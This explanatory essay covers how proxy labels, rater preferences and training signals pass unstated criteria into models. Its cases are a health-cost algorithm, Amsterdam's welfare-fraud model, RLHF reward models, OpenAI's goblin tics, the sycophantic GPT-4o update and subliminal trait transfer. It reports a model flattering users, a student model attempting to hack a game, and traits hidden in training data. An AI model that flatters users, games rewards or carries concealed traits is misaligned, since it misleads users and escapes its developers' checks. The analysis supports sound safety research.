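An organisation can avoid copying its staff's decisions by training a model on outcomes instead. But the outcome it cares about may be hard to record, so it often uses a *proxy label*, a recorded quantity that stands in for that outcome.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial program that American health systems used to select patients with complex needs for extra help. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply such tools to about 200 million people a year. The program used each patient's predicted health costs as a risk score. Because Black patients had less access to care, their care cost less than that of equally ill White patients. As a result, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same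 score, with more signs of uncontrolled illness. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise Black patients' share of those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

In an invented example, two patients have the same illnesses, and full treatment would cost $10,000 a year for each. One receives all of it. The other lives far from a clinic, can't take time off work, and receives $6,000 worth. A model that predicts both costs perfectly will rank the first patient higher, and a scheme that helps everyone with a predicted cost above $8,000 will leave out the second. How much care a patient was able to get is then an effective criterion, and it is an unstated one if the scheme is described as being for the sickest patients.

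Predicting costs more accurately doesn't fix this. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* notes that the real program predicted costs equally well for Black and White patients. An auditor who compared its accuracy across the two groups would therefore have found nothing wrong. The fix is to choose a label closer to illness. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that Obermeyer and colleagues later developed a corrected version, and cautions that the original findings concern one program at one academic medical centre.

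Adding more data can even make a model worse at its real task. Analysts often assume that an extra feature is harmless, because the learner will ignore it if it is useless. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, prove that this can fail when a proxy label differs from the truth in a systematic way. Courts want to know whether a defendant will commit another crime (Y), but the available records show only whether the police arrest him again. Let Ŷ be the prediction of rearrest from past arrests alone, and let U be the adjustment the model makes once it also knows the neighbourhood. Among people with the same arrest record, U averages zero. Adding the neighbourhood therefore changes the model's squared error, measured against actual crime, by

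E[(Ŷ + U − Y)²] − E[(Ŷ − Y)²] = E[U²] − 2E[U·Y]

The first term on the right is positive whenever the neighbourhood changes any prediction. The error therefore grows unless the adjustment is related to actual crime, in the right direction and strongly enough.

In policing, a model trained to predict arrests can easily adjust risk scores in the wrong direction. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives where the police patrol heavily. If neighbourhood has little effect on behaviour, that person probably committed fewer offences, because each one was more likely to lead to an arrest. The police are also more likely to arrest that person again, so the model raises their risk score even though they probably offend less. This will look like an improvement when the model is tested on held-back arrest records.

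If the proxy differed from the truth only by independent random noise, extra features would generally help. To tell whether this is the case, analysts need to know how the records came about, and they usually can't observe the true outcome. Even Zanger-Tishler and colleagues, who used 25,918 real felony cases, had to simulate who reoffended.

### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam's welfare department started designing its Smart Check model in 2019, the year a scandal broke over a national algorithm for detecting childcare-benefit fraud. Smart Check was meant to replace caseworkers in deciding which welfare applications needed investigating. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of them. It later gave the code and test results to the news organisations Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and *Trouw*, whose joint account appears in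 the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

The city chose an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model designed to let people follow how it reaches its predictions. The model used 15 features, including an applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins such as postcodes. They used the results of 3,400 past investigations as labels. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* adds that the city admitted these labels were open to subjective interpretation.

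The first test used applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators rechecked the ones the model had flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports published the following rates for this first model.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, among all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, among all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
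| Wrongly flagged, among those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city judged fairness by the measure in the second row because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that measure, the model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants about 30% more often than Dutch ones. It wrongly flagged people with non-Western nationalities almost twice as often as people with Western ones, and men 14% more often than women. By the measure in the last row, the model treated Dutch applicants worse. When groups differ in the share of people who really need investigating, narrowing one of these gaps tends to widen another.

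When the city ran the same check on the caseworkers, it found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, so the model had not simply copied them. The way the city got its labels may explain this. If caseworkers send Dutch applicants to the investigators on weaker grounds, more of those investigations find nothing, and a model trained only on investigated cases will rate Dutch applicants as lower risk. The published rates fit this explanation, since they imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in the data needed investigating, compared with 47% of the Dutch. Biased labels or a real difference between the groups could also produce these rates, so the explanation is only a guess.

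To repair the model, the developers *reweighted* its training data, making some examples count more than others. Suppose the data contain 100 non-Western applicants, 60 of them labelled as needing investigation, and 100 Western applicants, 40 of them with that label. Giving each of the 60 a weight of 5/6 and each of the 40 a weight of 1.25 brings both groups to a weighted total of 50. Swapping the weights for the remaining applicants brings their totals to 50 as well. Nationality then no longer predicts the label in the weighted data, so features that only indicate nationality are less useful for predicting it. The city weighted its data in the same directions, then retrained the model.

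In the next test, the gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared, but the gap between men and women remained. Among applicants who didn't need investigating, full-time parents had already been more likely to be flagged, and the reweighting widened that gap. The city hadn't checked for this. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned it that correcting for one group could leave hard-to-detect unfairness to smaller groups, such as migrant women.

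The city piloted Smart Check on nearly 1,600 real applications in the spring and summer of 2023. The system flagged more people than the caseworkers had, and was no better at finding cases that needed investigating. It now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones.

More than half of the training examples had the label "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people, so the model probably flagged too many people because its cut-off score was too low. The reversed bias is harder to explain. The second model reportedly differed from the first in its weighting, which the city based on nationality alone, yet the gender gap reversed too. That could come from the reweighting, the different mix of applicants in the pilot, or partly from chance. Lighthouse Reports offers no firm explanation. It had to rely on the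 city's figures, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results.

Unlike the St George's program, Smart Check had no nationality or gender setting. Any disadvantage it caused particular groups came through features such as assets and addresses. Applicants could learn about these features only in outline. *Researchworthiness*, the Municipality of Amsterdam's entry in a public register of government algorithms, lists broad kinds of data, including income, assets and housing situation. The city also wrote there that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. The entry doesn't mention the reweighting or identify the answers that raised an applicant's score.

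In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. Paul de Koning, who managed it, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model wasn't discriminating, though he would have liked about another year to work on it. Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser, said in 2025 that the city would not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again.

### Were the human deciders any better?

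Amsterdam went back to its caseworkers' process, which its own analysis had found to be biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, points out that going back was itself a decision, because that process has biases too. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asks why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than human staff, when nobody had tried to correct the caseworkers' bias systematically.

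Lowry and Macpherson similarly say the St George's program was "merely reflecting" bias already in the system. That explains well where the bias came from, but it doesn't show that the program was no worse than the panel. The two could have penalised names differently even with a high overall correlation between them. The program also applied its penalties to every applicant, whereas a dissenting assessor on the panel might sometimes have disregarded them. However, the written rules gave the Commission proof that it could hardly have got from a panel's private judgements. Collier and Burke had already published an article accusing other London medical schools of discrimination, but the evidence that settled a case came from the program at their own school.

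Comparing the health-cost program with human selectors would leave out the main choice, which was what label the program should predict. A health system can use a program that predicts illness instead of spending.

Amsterdam compared two versions of its model with its caseworkers. The first was more biased overall than the caseworkers, but in testing the reweighted version looked fairer than they did. During the pilot, the model replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city had no human results from the same period to compare with the model's. The evidence therefore doesn't show whether the model or the caseworkers would have treated applicants more fairly in normal use. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but had postponed it several times by mid-2025.

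Even when people make the decisions, their criteria enter records that someone may later use to train a model. *Minister seeks inquiry into benefit fines for non-Dutch surnames* (Gore-Langton, 2026) describes an internal analysis of the fraud unit at UWV, a Dutch benefits agency, which found that the unit fined people with non-Dutch surnames more often and more harshly. A model trained to predict those fines would learn the surname penalty. Even if the surnames were deleted first, the model could learn the penalty from other columns that correlate with them.

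## How do ratings, rewards and generated text pass criteria to language models?

Developers train chatbots partly on people's judgements of chatbot answers, so a chatbot can learn its raters' habits, much as the bank's model learned the habits of its loan officers. A rater sees two answers to the same question and picks the one they think is better. The developer collects thousands of these picks as *preference data* and trains the chatbot to write answers that raters would pick.

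### From a rater's pick to a chatbot's habit

The standard method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). It needs a second model, the *reward model*, which gives each answer a score, r. Developers fit the scores to the raters' picks with the formula

Pr(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If A and B have equal scores, A has a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 0.41 raises that to 60%. The chatbot then writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more probable. Most developers add a penalty for drifting too far from the chatbot's original behaviour. If β is the strength of the penalty and π₀(y) is the original probability of answer y, perfect training would give

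π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β)

Suppose the bank builds a chatbot for its customers and asks raters to pick the more accurate answer. When two answers are equally accurate, the raters pick the longer one 60% of the time, so the reward model scores longer answers 0.41 higher. If the chatbot originally wrote long answers half the time and β is 0.1, perfect training multiplies the odds of a long answer by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. The chatbot then writes long answers 98% of the time, although the raters preferred them only slightly. Real training usually stops short of this, but it still makes long answers more common.

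Length is now an effective criterion of the reward model, because padding an answer raises its score even when the answer becomes no more accurate. The criterion is unstated, because the bank told its raters and customers only about accuracy. A chatbot doesn't accept or refuse people as a loan model does, so the criterion appears as a habit of writing longer answers.

### What the raters add

Rating instructions often don't specify the criteria. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) observe in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* that people who collect ratings from experts often think it isn't their place to tell the experts what to consider. The reward model then has to learn the criteria from the experts' choices.

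Hou and colleagues studied what influences such choices, using a regression to separate the effects of several features in 12,249 comparisons. In each comparison, a researcher had chosen between two answers to a scientific question, both with citations. An answer was 1.8 percentage points more likely to win for each standard deviation of extra variety in its sources, and 3.5 percentage points less likely for each standard deviation of extra citations. A smaller set of 169 comparisons showed the same two tendencies. Raters in that set also sensibly marked down answers whose citations didn't match their reference lists.

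Many developers now use language models as raters because they cost less than people. When Hou and colleagues gave the same comparisons to four of these *LLM judges*, none showed the human raters' strong dislike of mismatched citations. In the larger set, two of the judges strongly favoured longer answers, though the human raters had shown no reliable preference about length. Hou and colleagues also made counterfactual pairs by changing one answer's reference list but not its text. Wrong publication years made all four judges less likely to choose the answer. Plausible but wrong past years had a larger effect than impossible future ones, so the dates affected the judges' choices, but apparently not through a check of whether they were possible.

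Human raters may not have a settled preference to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and another actionable. Some raters have no opinion but answer because the task requires it. Using two public datasets, Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict about harm for 18.6% of prompts. A developer's rule for discarding raters can therefore affect what a reward model treats as harmful.

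Asking raters for their reasons only partly solves the problem. In an experiment in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 participants each picked one of two chatbot answers and then had to justify the choice. On some trials, the justification page showed the rejected answer as if the participant had picked it. Participants missed 91% of these swaps, and some praised details that appeared only in the answer they had rejected.

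Wu then trained reward models on preference data after randomly reversing some of the picks. Reversing 10% lowered the models' accuracy by 0.9 percentage points, which few developers would notice. Reversing half removes all information about what raters preferred, yet the models' scores still rose with answer length, with a correlation of 0.39 compared with 0.16 for the original picks. A reward model can thus favour long answers even when its training data show no preference for them.

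Ordinary bugs can also corrupt the choice of winning answer. Wu recalls a scoring error in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, that people found only by inspecting the data months after release. Correcting it changed the winning answer in nearly half of the examples.

### Reading criteria out of preference data

Hou and colleagues chose which features to test, so they could find only criteria they had thought of. In *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2026), Movva, Milli and colleagues instead extract the features from the data. They convert each answer in a pair into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one embedding from the other. A *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that rebuilds its input from a few features, then represents each difference using about four of its 32 features.

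At this stage a feature is only a number. A language model looks at five pairs in which the feature is strong and writes a short description of what distinguishes the answers, such as "uses emojis". Another model uses that description to label 300 new pairs, and the researchers keep the feature only if the labels match its values better than chance would allow. Finally, they estimate its effect on the raters' picks with the regression

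Pr(A beats B) = σ(α + βⱼzⱼ + γℓ)

Here σ is the same S-shaped function as in the reward model's formula, zⱼ is how much more of feature j answer A has, and ℓ is the difference in length. The coefficient βⱼ, which is unrelated to the training penalty β, gives the feature's effect between answers of equal length. Movva and colleagues convert it into a change in the chance of winning. They applied the method to seven datasets, leaving out questions with objectively correct answers. Some of their results appear below.

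| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in chance of winning (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena (public votes between chatbots) | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| LMArena | Refuses the user's request | −31 |
| HH-RLHF (paid raters) | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| PRISM (raters in many countries) | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
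| Community Alignment (raters in several countries) | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit (votes on comments) | Makes a joke instead of giving advice | +3 |

Raters in HH-RLHF favoured refusing dangerous requests, while LMArena voters penalised refusals more than any other feature. Developers often mix such datasets, and the balance between these criteria depends partly on how much of each they use.

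The result for sustainability shows how a reward model could learn a criterion that its raters never held. About three quarters of the raters in that dataset described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning, so hostility to environmentalism probably doesn't explain the result. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the question. A reward model could still learn to penalize it everywhere, including in answers to people who asked about it.

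The people who generate the answers limit which criteria raters can express, because raters can only express a criterion if the answers in a pair differ on it. If every answer is polite, the raters' choices contain no information about politeness. Raters for PRISM and Community Alignment got the same instructions, but PRISM's answers came from 21 models and differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to engage. Community Alignment's answers came from one model prompted to give answers with diverse values, and they differed more in content.

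For LMArena, the researchers tested whether the votes against refusals affected a reward model. Most of the strongest examples paired a proper refusal of a toxic request with an unsafe reply, and voters overwhelmingly chose the unsafe one. A small reward model trained on the votes identified the safe answer in only 8.9% of cases in a standard test, where guessing would get 25%. Reversing the votes in the 1,000 strongest examples raised this to 46.2%, with no measurable loss in other areas such as mathematics. This is good evidence that the reward model had learned the criterion from those votes, though the researchers did not train a chatbot with it.

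On average, the described features achieved 67% of a conventional reward model's improvement over guessing, so the raters' choices may also depend on criteria that nobody has named. Movva and colleagues also caution that their effects are correlations, so the features may not have caused the raters' choices. This matters less for tracing criteria into a reward model, because a model can learn to use any feature that predicts those choices.

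### The goblins

Models can also pick up criteria from rewards meant to produce a particular style. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), such rewards gave its models a habit of putting goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. The habit was unintended, unlike the hidden objectives that researchers sometimes plant in models to test auditors.

After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI started looking into its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the word "goblin" in a few responses asked for it to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but this did not seem especially alarming at the time.

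Mentions of creatures increased further with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI investigated again. Most of them were in responses to users who had selected a personality called "Nerdy". This personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. The published part of the personality's instructions calls for playful language and does not mention creatures.

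OpenAI suspected that training was amplifying the habit. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score outputs containing either word higher, and did so in 76.2% of the datasets audited. Two outputs for one task differ in more than a single word, so the signal might have favoured a generally whimsical style that often accompanies those words. Replacing "goblin" with a duller word and scoring the output again would have created a counterfactual pair and helped to settle this, but OpenAI does not report doing so.

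The signal applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions. But as creature words became more common under those instructions, they increased by nearly the same proportion without them. The same weights produce both kinds of response, so training that makes a word more likely in one setting can make it more likely in another. OpenAI also suggests a feedback loop. Developers reuse a model's outputs as examples in later fine-tuning, so a rewarded tic can end up in the training data.

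OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become tics, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate. This makes it plausible that reusing model outputs as training data reinforced the tics, but OpenAI doesn't report a training run without those outputs, so it's unclear how much they contributed.

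In March 2026 OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, and GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned goblins less often. OpenAI also removed the reward signal from training and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had a Nerdy personality. Employees noticed the habit as soon as they tested GPT-5.5 in Codex. OpenAI added an instruction there to suppress it, but the instruction didn't remove the tendency from the model's weights.

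### The GPT-4o rollback

A year earlier, OpenAI had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o because it made the model *sycophantic*, or too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models, explicitly discouraged this.

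The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A simple calculation shows how reweighting can do this. Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.2 lower than a frank one on the main signal but 0.5 higher on users' ratings. If the main signal has a weight of 0.9 and users' ratings 0.1, flattery changes the total by

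0.9 × (−0.2) + 0.1 × 0.5 = −0.13

With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the change is +0.08, and training starts to favour flattery. Both signals are the same as before, so an auditor who examined each one separately would not see the difference between the two versions.

OpenAI's tests before launch also looked good. In A/B tests, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and compared measures that included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These tests were poorly suited to finding the fault, because a model trained to get thumbs-ups should do well on them. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its launch process, and it went ahead because users seemed to like the update.

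The rollout finished on 25 April 2025. Two days later OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm, and on 28 April it began restoring the previous version. It could remove the criterion this way because it still had a model from before the change. With GPT-5.5, the goblins were already in the data before training finished. OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when the metrics are good. Its explanation of the cause is still what it called an early assessment, and it published no experiment that separated the effect of the new signal from the effects of the other changes.

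### Traits in data that show no sign of them

OpenAI could find goblins by searching for the word. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect, which they named *subliminal learning*, that such a search would miss. In one experiment, they told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and asked it to continue lists of random-looking numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything other than numbers and fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest. The student then named owls as its favourite animal more often.

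Later experiments differ on when this works. Much of the disagreement concerns *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves a model's original weight matrix W₀ alone and adds a correction:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

Only the matrices B and A change during training, and α sets the size of the correction. The *rank* r limits how many independent directions the correction can have. Full fine-tuning has no such limit. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that traits passed most strongly at intermediate ranks and not at all under full fine-tuning. They concluded that the effect was a by-product of LoRA.

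That conclusion now looks too strong. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) adjusted the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, separately for every rank, and found that transfer fell steadily as the rank rose. With 25,800 number lists from a cat-loving teacher, a student trained with rank-1 LoRA named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, and a fully fine-tuned one 3%. Penalising large changes to the weights or adding more number lists also produced strong transfer in high-rank students that had otherwise barely acquired the trait. Feng and colleagues reported each set-up at the learning rate that gave the most transfer, so their figures show what is possible rather than what a typical developer would get.

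One explanation is that the instruction to love owls shifts the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction and slightly alters the numbers it writes. A student built from the same original model can match those numbers by making the same shift, which also gives it a liking for owls. Restrictions on training may favour this simple solution over memorising patterns in the numbers. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), removing the direction while generating the training data prevented transfer, which supports this explanation. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found that transfer became much more reliable and no longer needed LoRA when researchers added such a direction to the teacher directly instead of using a written instruction.

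The effect is strongest when teacher and student share an original model, though Feng and colleagues found weak transfer between different models. Nief and colleagues saw no transfer in Llama 3.1. They also found that transfer usually depended on using the same *system prompt*, the standing instructions before a conversation, in training and testing. One set of students trained to like wolves mentioned them in 8.9% of answers before training. After training, they did so in 50.4% of answers with the training prompt but only 12.9% with no prompt, so a developer who tested without the prompt would have seen little of the effect.

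Related methods can pass traits between unrelated models more easily by using a teacher model's answers to ordinary questions. Feng and colleagues note that people and LLM judges can often find traces of the teacher's preference in those answers, so it is less well hidden than in lists of numbers.

Teacher models can also transmit traits other than favourite animals. In one experiment in *Beyond Owls* (2026), students trained only on numbers tried to hack a game in 58.3% of attempts. The student may also acquire a trait close to the teacher's instead of the same one. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students' preference for a related colour sometimes increased more than their preference for the teacher's favourite, so a test for the exact trait could miss the change.

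Existing preference data can carry a trait in the same way, without anyone writing new answers. In *logit-linear selection*, which Feng and colleagues also tested, researchers choose a system prompt s that describes the trait. For each question p with a winning answer r⁺ and a losing answer r⁻, they calculate

w = [log π(r⁺ | p, s) − log π(r⁻ | p, s)] − [log π(r⁺ | p) − log π(r⁻ | p)]

w is high if the prompt strengthens the model's preference for the winner. Training a student on only the high-scoring pairs can give it the trait, even though the student never sees the prompt. Even if people made every pick, the new criterion can come entirely from the choice of which picks to keep.

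A judge's scores alone can also pass on a preference. In an experiment Kim and Choi (2026) report in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, a small student model wrote lists of invented syllables or numbers, and a judge model with a favourite animal scored them. The student saw none of the judge's text. In 17 of 48 such experiments, the student's preference moved measurably towards the judge's animal, compared with a student whose judge favoured another. The shifts were small, roughly a 7% change in the relative probability of the two animals' names, and often did not change the student's answers. Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge belonged to a different model family from the student.

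These experiments show that a developer can't rule out an inherited trait by reading the training data. They don't show that the traits of deployed chatbots commonly spread this way. Most of the experiments used small models, narrow training data and teachers with deliberately exaggerated preferences.

### Are these criteria what users want?

A developer could reply that training on people's choices is meant to capture preferences they can't easily put into words. This is convincing for some criteria. Movva and colleagues found that people consistently preferred direct, relevant answers, and few users would object to a chatbot that tends to give them.

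It is less clear whether raters want length for its own sake. In the PRISM dataset, 1,396 people first said how much they valued qualities such as factuality and helpfulness, then rated chatbot answers out of 100. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, found that each standard deviation of extra length was associated with 5.56 more points, although the survey had never asked about length. Some of this reflects real taste, since people who asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight. But people also perceived longer answers as more factual and informative. If they reward length because they take it as a sign of facts, a chatbot that learns to pad its answers gives them length without the facts they wanted. Ratings alone are not enough to tell which reason a rater had.

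Pooling all raters' choices can also override minority preferences. Raters in Community Alignment strongly preferred bullet points to paragraphs on average, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of them preferred paragraphs. A chatbot trained with a single reward model would give those people bullet points too. OpenAI acknowledges in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that one default personality can't suit all 500 million people then using ChatGPT each week.

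Popularity with users is a weak defence of these criteria, because users may also want something that harms them or someone else. The people who tried the sycophantic GPT-4o seemed to like it, and LMArena's voters got the unsafe answers they preferred, but other people could suffer the consequences.

A criterion is worth stating even when users want it. Some people enjoyed the goblins, and because OpenAI had suppressed them in Codex with a written instruction, it could publish a command that removes the instruction for anyone who wants them back.

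## Could designers avoid bringing in criteria of their own?

A developer who wanted to keep personal judgement out of a system might have it learn what people want by watching what they do. Stuart Armstrong, who worked at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, argues that this can't work unless someone adds assumptions about what people want or how rational they are. He also argues that programmers often add such assumptions while thinking they are only fixing bugs.

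### Debugging a clickbait filter

In Armstrong's example, a company such as Facebook wants to show its users less clickbait. The programmers pick some posts they consider clickbait, study how people engage with them, and train a neural network to recognise similar engagement elsewhere. This produces many candidate posts. The programmers label the clear cases of clickbait and of other content, and add both to the training and test data. After a few rounds, they decide the filter is good enough and switch it on. They then audit its results occasionally. They also inspect the features the network uses and remove any that seem to be mistakes, as they might with an image network that had learned to recognise dumbbells partly by looking for human arms.

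Armstrong accepts that this could produce a working filter, but he argues that the programmers use their own idea of clickbait at every stage. That idea determines which posts they start with, how they label the candidates, when they stop, what they count as an error in an audit and which features they remove.

Suppose the filter starts to catch personality quizzes with titles like "What kind of bread are you?" A programmer who thinks quizzes waste people's time would think it was working correctly, but a colleague who enjoys them would consider this a bug, label 500 quizzes as harmless and retrain the network. Whether the site hides quizzes then depends on which programmer was on duty. If the company tells users only that it hides posts they click on but don't want, then whether a post is a quiz can be an unstated criterion. This differs from selective debugging, where programmers' expectations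 affect where they look for faults, because here their opinions determine what counts as a fault.

Programmers who build a filter for photographs of dogs make the same kinds of choice. But apart from a few ambiguous cases, whether a photograph shows a dog is a fairly objective fact, and the programmers' corrections bring the filter closer to it. Armstrong defines clickbait roughly as something a person is likely to click on but wouldn't ultimately want to see. Saying that someone didn't ultimately want to see a post makes a claim about their preferences and treats their click as a mistake. The company can record clicks, but its log doesn't show which ones were mistakes.

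Armstrong expects this to cause trouble when the filter is used on new kinds of post. He thinks human ideas about preferences are a patchwork left by evolution, not a single natural category, so programmers' assumptions will work badly in unfamiliar cases. Each failure will need another patch, which brings in more assumptions. He advises programmers to look for cases where users would disagree with them, which is easier if programmers realise they are making assumptions.

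### Any preference can fit any behaviour

Armstrong's argument rests on a theorem in Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. It concerns *inverse reinforcement learning*, the attempt to work out what someone wants from what they do. The theorem uses three functions:

- The *policy*, π, gives the action that the person takes in every possible situation.
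- The *reward function*, R, gives each action in each situation a score from −1 to 1 for how much the person wants it.
- The *planner*, p, turns a reward function into a policy. It contains all of the person's rationality, biases and blunders.

The person's behaviour is what the planner produces from the reward function:

p(R) = π

Armstrong and Mindermann make the task as easy as possible by assuming that the observer already knows π completely. The observer can predict what the person would do in any situation, so further watching adds nothing. The observer only has to split π into p and R.

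According to the theorem, for any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. To prove it, let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. Then p(R) = π. Behaviour alone therefore doesn't rule out any reward function. Such results are called *no-free-lunch theorems* because they show that a method can't succeed without assumptions about the problem.

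Suppose Clara eats a slice of cake every day, although she could decline it. At least three explanations fit.

| Explanation | Reward for eating | Reward for declining | Clara's planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| She is rational and likes cake | 1 | 0 | Picks the action with the highest reward |
| She is anti-rational and dislikes cake | −1 | 0 | Picks the action with the lowest reward |
| She is indifferent | 0 | 0 | Eats cake whatever the rewards are |

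All three predict that Clara will eat the cake. But a household robot that tried to satisfy her preferences would serve cake if it thought she was rational, hide it if it thought she was anti-rational, and have no reason to do either if it thought she was indifferent.

Armstrong and Mindermann call these explanations *degenerate*, and all three can fit everything Clara does. The rational version gives a reward of 1 to whatever she does in each situation and 0 to everything else. On this version, if she drops the cake on the floor, she wanted to drop it. Her friends would give a more complicated account, in which she enjoys cake, wants to eat less of it, and gives in when there is some in the kitchen. Their account is more believable, but it doesn't fit her behaviour any better.

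*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) contains a related proof about collecting more data. Suppose two possible worlds would produce exactly the same records of a person, but the person prefers action a₀ in one and a₁ in the other. A procedure that sees only the records must choose a₀ with the same probability, Q(a₀), in both worlds, and likewise for a₁. Since

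Q(a₀) + Q(a₁) ≤ 1,

the procedure is right at most half the time in at least one of the worlds. Longer records of the same kind don't change this. Reliable statements from the person could, and so could an experiment or a good reason to exclude one of the worlds. The clickbait company could ask users the next day whether they were glad to have seen a post, but it would then be assuming that their answers are a better guide to what they want than their clicks.

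### Why simplicity doesn't settle the question

When several explanations fit the evidence equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of something, K, as the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it.

Take any explanation (p, R) that fits Clara's behaviour. Someone who has a program for the explanation can turn it into a program for her behaviour by adding a short instruction to apply p to R. Therefore

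K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + a small constant.

Conversely, someone who has a program for π needs only a few more lines to write a degenerate explanation, such as "score 1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else, then pick the highest score". Therefore

K(degenerate explanation) ≤ K(π) + a small constant.

Put together, these mean that no explanation can be much simpler than the degenerate ones.

Simplicity also can't distinguish Clara's preferences from their exact opposite. For any planner p, define a reversed planner −p by the rule −p(R) = p(−R). Then

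−p(−R) = p(R) = π.

If Clara wants R and pursues it with planner p, her behaviour is the same as if she wanted the opposite of R and pursued it with the reversed planner. The second explanation is only a couple of minus signs longer.

Both arguments depend on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the single symbol "0" stands for the true explanation of Clara's behaviour and every other explanation takes a very long program, so that the simplest explanation would be the true one. Switching languages changes program lengths by no more than a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their claims to "reasonable" languages, in which short programs can apply a planner to a reward function or reverse a sign. They acknowledge that defining "reasonable" is an open problem. This gap doesn't help a designer who wants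 to avoid assumptions, because the designer would already have to know what Clara wants in order to pick a language on the grounds that it makes the true explanation short.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true explanation is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones, because it would have to specify the strength of every bias. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to explain why this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong gives a shorter version of the argument in *Preferences and biases, the information argument*: a person's preferences and biases together contain more information than their behaviour, so the extra information has to come from somewhere else.

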